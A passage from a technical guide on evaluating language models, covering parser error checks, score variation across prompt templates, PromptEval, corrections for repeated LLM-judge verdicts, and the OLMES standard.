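These limits are one-sided because the question is how high the parser's error rate could be. The usual two-sided 95% intervals for 100 responses have slightly higher upper limits, 3.6% and 7.0%.

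In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, and used a search pattern to extract the number of the chosen answer. To check the pattern, they read 100 responses from each model. They found no extraction errors for 16 models and two for Llama 3.1 8B. Because they checked only 100 responses per model, the true error rate could be as high as 3% for any one of the 16 and 6% for Llama.

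Each sample of 100 covered three questionnaires in four versions, or about eight responses per combination. Even if the parser read all eight correctly, its true error rate for that combination could be as high as about 31%. The check therefore supports the parser's overall accuracy for each model, but it could easily miss a failure limited to one version of one questionnaire, so the people checking the parser need a sample from every template.

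The number of responses checked for parsing errors should depend on how close the models' accuracies are. If a check of 100 responses per model finds no errors, the parser could still be misreading up to 3% of a model's responses. That could lower the model's accuracy by up to three points, so parsing could still explain a two-point gap between models. If a check of 300 responses per model finds no errors, the largest plausible loss falls to one point.

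### Reporting results over several templates

Suppose an evaluator tests two models on the same 1,000 items with five templates and counts unusable answers as wrong. The results, in percent, might look like this:

| | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 | Template 4 | Template 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, accuracy | 81 | 79 | 80 | 72 | 78 | 78.0 |
| Model B, accuracy | 77 | 76 | 78 | 75 | 74 | 76.0 |
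| A minus B | +4 | +3 | +2 | −3 | +4 | +2.0 |
| Model A, coverage | 98 | 97 | 98 | 88 | 98 | 95.8 |
| Model B, coverage | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99.0 |

A has the higher mean, but B has the higher minimum (74% against 72%) and varies less across templates (a standard deviation of 1.6 points against 3.5).

Judging by the coverage rows, A's low score with template 4 may be due to unusable answers. If the evaluator drops those answers, A scores 81.8% with that template and leads B with all five templates. The evaluator should report accuracy both with and without the unusable answers, and should read them.

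The worst score tends to fall as the evaluator adds templates, because each one is another chance to find a bad template. The report should therefore state how many templates were tested, since the worst score from five templates is not comparable with the worst from fifty.

To compare the models, the evaluator should use the differences between them and not two separate error margins. Let $A_{it}$ be 1 if model A is right on item $i$ with template $t$ and 0 otherwise, and define $B_{it}$ the same way. With $T$ templates, the average difference on an item is

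$$d_i = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} (A_{it} - B_{it})$$

The mean of $d_i$ is A's lead, and its standard error is the standard deviation of $d_i$ divided by the square root of the number of items. If that standard deviation is 0.30, the standard error is 0.95 points, and the 95% interval for A's lead runs from about 0.1 to 3.9 points. This interval accounts for the uncertainty from sampling items, but it applies only to these five templates.

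To make a claim about similar templates in general, the evaluator can treat the five differences in the table as a sample. Their standard deviation is 2.9 points, which gives a 95% interval for the mean difference of −1.6 to 5.6 points. A leads on average across these five templates, but five are too few to show that it would lead on others. Adding the squared standard errors for items and templates and taking the square root gives a combined standard error of 1.6 points, which allows for both new items and new templates but slightly overstates the uncertainty.

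An evaluation can also report the share of items a model gets right under every template. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks* (Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues, 2025) measures this share across 26 altered versions of each question in a five-option medical exam. The versions reorder the options, remove some or add "none of the above". GPT-4o's share was at least 10 points lower than its accuracy on the original questions. The parser reads only the first token of each response, so a model that sometimes put another word before its answer would look inconsistent even if it always chose the same option.

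Cavalin and colleagues combine the original accuracy $M$ and the all-versions accuracy $B$ into a single score, $M \times (1 - (M - B))$. This score can be lower for a model with a higher original accuracy. Suppose two models each answer all versions of a question correctly for 10% of the questions. The model with an original accuracy of 60% scores 0.30, while the model with 90% scores 0.18. Reporting $M$ and $B$ separately avoids this problem.

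### Where the variation comes from

Adding items, adding templates and adding parsers each reduce a different part of the uncertainty in a score. The table shows an invented example for a model with about 80% accuracy, with variances in squared percentage points.

| Source of variation | Variance | Divide by the number of | 1,000 items, one template | 10,000 items, one template | 1,000 items, five templates |
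|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some items are harder | 900 | items | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Single answers change with the template | 700 | items × templates | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Some templates give higher averages | 4 | templates | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.80 |
| Some parsers give higher averages | 1 | parsers (one here) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Total** | | | 6.60 | 5.16 | 2.84 |
| **Standard error, in points** | | | 2.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |

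Testing ten times as many items barely reduces the uncertainty, because most of it comes from the template. Using five templates reduces it much more and takes only half as many responses. The evaluator should use the hand-read sample to decide which parser to trust rather than average over parsers, since the average of a good parser and a bad one is still wrong. The table leaves out combined effects, such as a parser that fails with only one template.

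In a comparison between models, an effect that all models share cancels out. If a template lowers every score by three points, the differences stay the same. A template or parser that suits one model better than another biases the comparison. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes this argument about LLM judges, and finds that only adding judges, not test items, reduces the error from judges that favour particular systems. It also runs each condition three times to measure random variation.

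A small pilot can show which source of variance is largest in a real test. In Messing's MMLU pilot, items were the largest source, so his method used all 200 available items before adding templates. At larger budgets, this roughly halved the error compared with running every item on one template. On a safety test scored by three LLM judges, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score and the prompt wording for less than 0.5%, so extra templates would have been a poor use of money.

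Many published error margins cover only part of this variation. Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests programming agents, bases its intervals on reruns of the same 89 tasks. Those intervals do not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. When Messing also accounted for the choice of tasks and of the software that runs the agents, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

### Estimating many templates from few runs

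Running 100 templates on every item takes 100 times as many model calls as running one. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PromptEval, which runs a small share of the template-item combinations and predicts the results for the rest.

Imagine a table with a row for each template and a column for each item, where every cell is right or wrong. PromptEval fills in a few cells, chosen so that each template and each item gets about the same number of runs. It then fits a model from educational testing, in which the probability of a right answer depends on how well the template works, $\theta_t$, and how hard the item is, $\beta_i$:

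$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_t - \beta_i)}}$$

If a template has $\theta_t = 1$, the model predicts a 73% chance of a correct answer on an item with $\beta_i = 0$ and a 27% chance on a harder one with $\beta_i = 2$. Each item has the same $\beta_i$ for every template, so running it with one template helps estimate its difficulty with the others. PromptEval can also use features of the templates, such as line breaks and colons, so that results from one template contribute to the estimates for similar ones.

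The estimated accuracy of a template combines the observed answers with the predictions for the other items:

$$\hat{S}_t = \frac{1}{N} \Big[ \sum_{i\ \text{run}} Y_{ti} + \sum_{i\ \text{not run}} \hat{P}_{ti} \Big]$$

$Y_{ti}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\hat{P}_{ti}$ is the predicted probability. The method estimates a score for every template, so the evaluator can find the median or the lowest 5%. Polo and colleagues suggest that the lowest 5% represents what a user who knows little about prompting might get, and the top 5% what an expert could achieve.

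An MMLU subject has about 250 questions on average, so 100 templates give about 25,000 combinations of template and question. The researchers could estimate the median template's accuracy well from 200 of these combinations, fewer than it takes to test one template on every question. Estimating the accuracy of the best and worst templates took more. By their estimate, accurate results across their tests required as much computation as two to four single-template evaluations.

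PromptEval's basic model assumes that a better template helps on every item, so it cannot represent a template that makes some items easier and others harder, although such effects may partly cancel out in the average. PromptEval also assumes that each answer was scored correctly, so if the parser fails on one template, that template will look bad. It cannot choose the templates either, a problem Polo and colleagues leave open.

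They also ran all 100 templates on 15 open models. Llama-3-70B-Instruct had the highest overall MMLU score with every template, but within single subjects, most models' best and worst templates were around 10 points apart on average. Using many templates is therefore more important for an evaluator who reports scores by subject than for one who reports only the overall MMLU score.

### Correcting repeated judgements

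Some evaluators ask an LLM judge several times whether an answer is right and take the majority verdict. This helps less than it seems to, because the judge often repeats its mistakes.

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured the problem with seven open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Each judged 250 answers ten times under three prompt conditions. If two judgements of the same answer have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ judgements contain as much information as

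$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. On the part of the data with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgements were worth between 1.1 and 1.8 independent ones.

Evaluators can still use repeated judgements to estimate a judge's error rates without knowing the correct verdicts. The standard method counts how many times out of $n$ the judge accepts each answer, then finds the accuracy and error rates that best explain the counts. It assumes that the answers fall into two groups, right and wrong, and that repeated judgements are independent.

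The standard method underestimates a judge's errors because it assumes that repeated judgements of the same answer are independent. If they were, a judge that accepts wrong answers 10% of the time would have a one in ten billion chance of accepting the same wrong answer ten times out of ten. But a real judge may accept a particular wrong answer every time, and the method then treats that answer as right. The method underestimated the judge's errors in all 42 combinations of judge, prompt and dataset that Zhang and Martinez tested.

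Their correction gives each answer its own probability of acceptance, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. The number of acceptances $k$ then follows a mixture of two beta-binomial distributions:

$$k \sim (1-a)\,\text{BetaBin}(n, w, \rho) + a\,\text{BetaBin}(n, 1-m, \rho)$$

Here $a$, $m$ and $w$ mean the same as in the earlier formula for misread answers, and the second value in each bracket is the average probability of acceptance. Some wrong answers can now have a high probability of acceptance without counting as right.

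The method needs several conditions:

- Each answer is either right or wrong.
- The judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones.
- The correlation is the same for right and wrong answers.
- Each answer has at least five judgements, because four are not always enough to estimate the correlation as well as the error rates.
- The judgements vary. If the judge always repeats itself, as it nearly always would at temperature zero, no number of repetitions can separate its errors from the model's accuracy.

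On the balanced data, the new method's 95% intervals for the accuracy and the false acceptance rate contained the true value 90% of the time. The standard method's intervals for the false acceptance rate did not contain the true value in any of the 42 settings. This evidence comes from a single task, which was comparing answers with a reference.

For most evaluators, correcting an overall score with a random sample of hand-checked verdicts is safer than using the model from Zhang and Martinez, who acknowledge that methods based on such a sample need fewer assumptions. Their model is most useful when hand labels are scarce or when someone needs the probability that each answer is right. It does not correct for the choice of judge prompt or for the errors of an ordinary parser, which makes the same mistake every time it reads the same text.

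### One standard, an average or the best template?

Evaluators can measure each model's accuracy with the same template for every model, its average accuracy over several templates, or its accuracy with the template that works best for it.

| Approach | Question it answers | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed standard | How do the models compare under conditions that anyone can repeat? | One run per model | The template may suit some models better |
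| Average over templates | How well does a model do when the wording varies? | One run per model and template, or fewer with PromptEval | The result depends on which templates are in the set |
| Best template for each model | How well can a model do after someone has tuned the prompt? | A run per model and template on development items, then one on test items | A template can win by luck |

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) developed OLMES, a standard from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, after finding that published scores on the same test often came from different procedures. OLMES shows what a fixed approach has to specify. On the harder part of ARC, one source put Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B less than a point apart, at 59.4% and 60.2%, while another reported 67.6% and 78.6%. The first pair of scores came from the cloze format and the second from lettered options.

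The OLMES standard covers ten multiple-choice tests. It fixes the exact wording, the spaces before the option letters, the test items, five solved examples with a balanced mix of answers, and the correction for answer length. The researchers chose the correction for each test by comparing four of them on 15 models. OLMES allows both the cloze format and lettered options, because small base models often cannot use the letters. Under OLMES, the two Llama models score 67.3% and 79.3%. The standard is for base models and scores answers by their probabilities, so it does not specify how to parse a chatbot's response.

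The EleutherAI evaluation harness, a software package that Biderman and colleagues maintain, can run tests with many different templates and scoring rules, so readers of a report need its version and the exact task settings as well as its name. It can support either a fixed standard or an average over prompts. Gu and colleagues designed OLMES to be easy to add to the harness, and Romanou and colleagues built a layer on top of it that edits the prompts of existing tests and then scores them as usual.

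Their results show the risk of relying on one template. A single edit changed the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases, although even a swap between two adjacent models counted as a change. Measuring this variation took more than 1,800 runs, and the runs with open models used about 300 hours of computing time on high-end chips.

Choosing the best template for each model suits a company that will tune its prompt anyway, but the highest score usually overstates the template's accuracy. If the scores of ten equally good templates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of two points, the highest score will be about three points too high on average. The evaluator should therefore choose the template using development items and report its accuracy on separate test items.

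*On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the top-ranked prompt often changed with the evaluation conditions, especially when the budget was small. It recommends choosing the prompt with the highest lower confidence bound, which is its average score minus a margin for uncertainty. A template that scores 81% with a margin of one point would beat one that scores 82% with a margin of four. For a fair comparison, every model needs the same number of candidate templates and development items, because more attempts give a model more chances of a lucky score.
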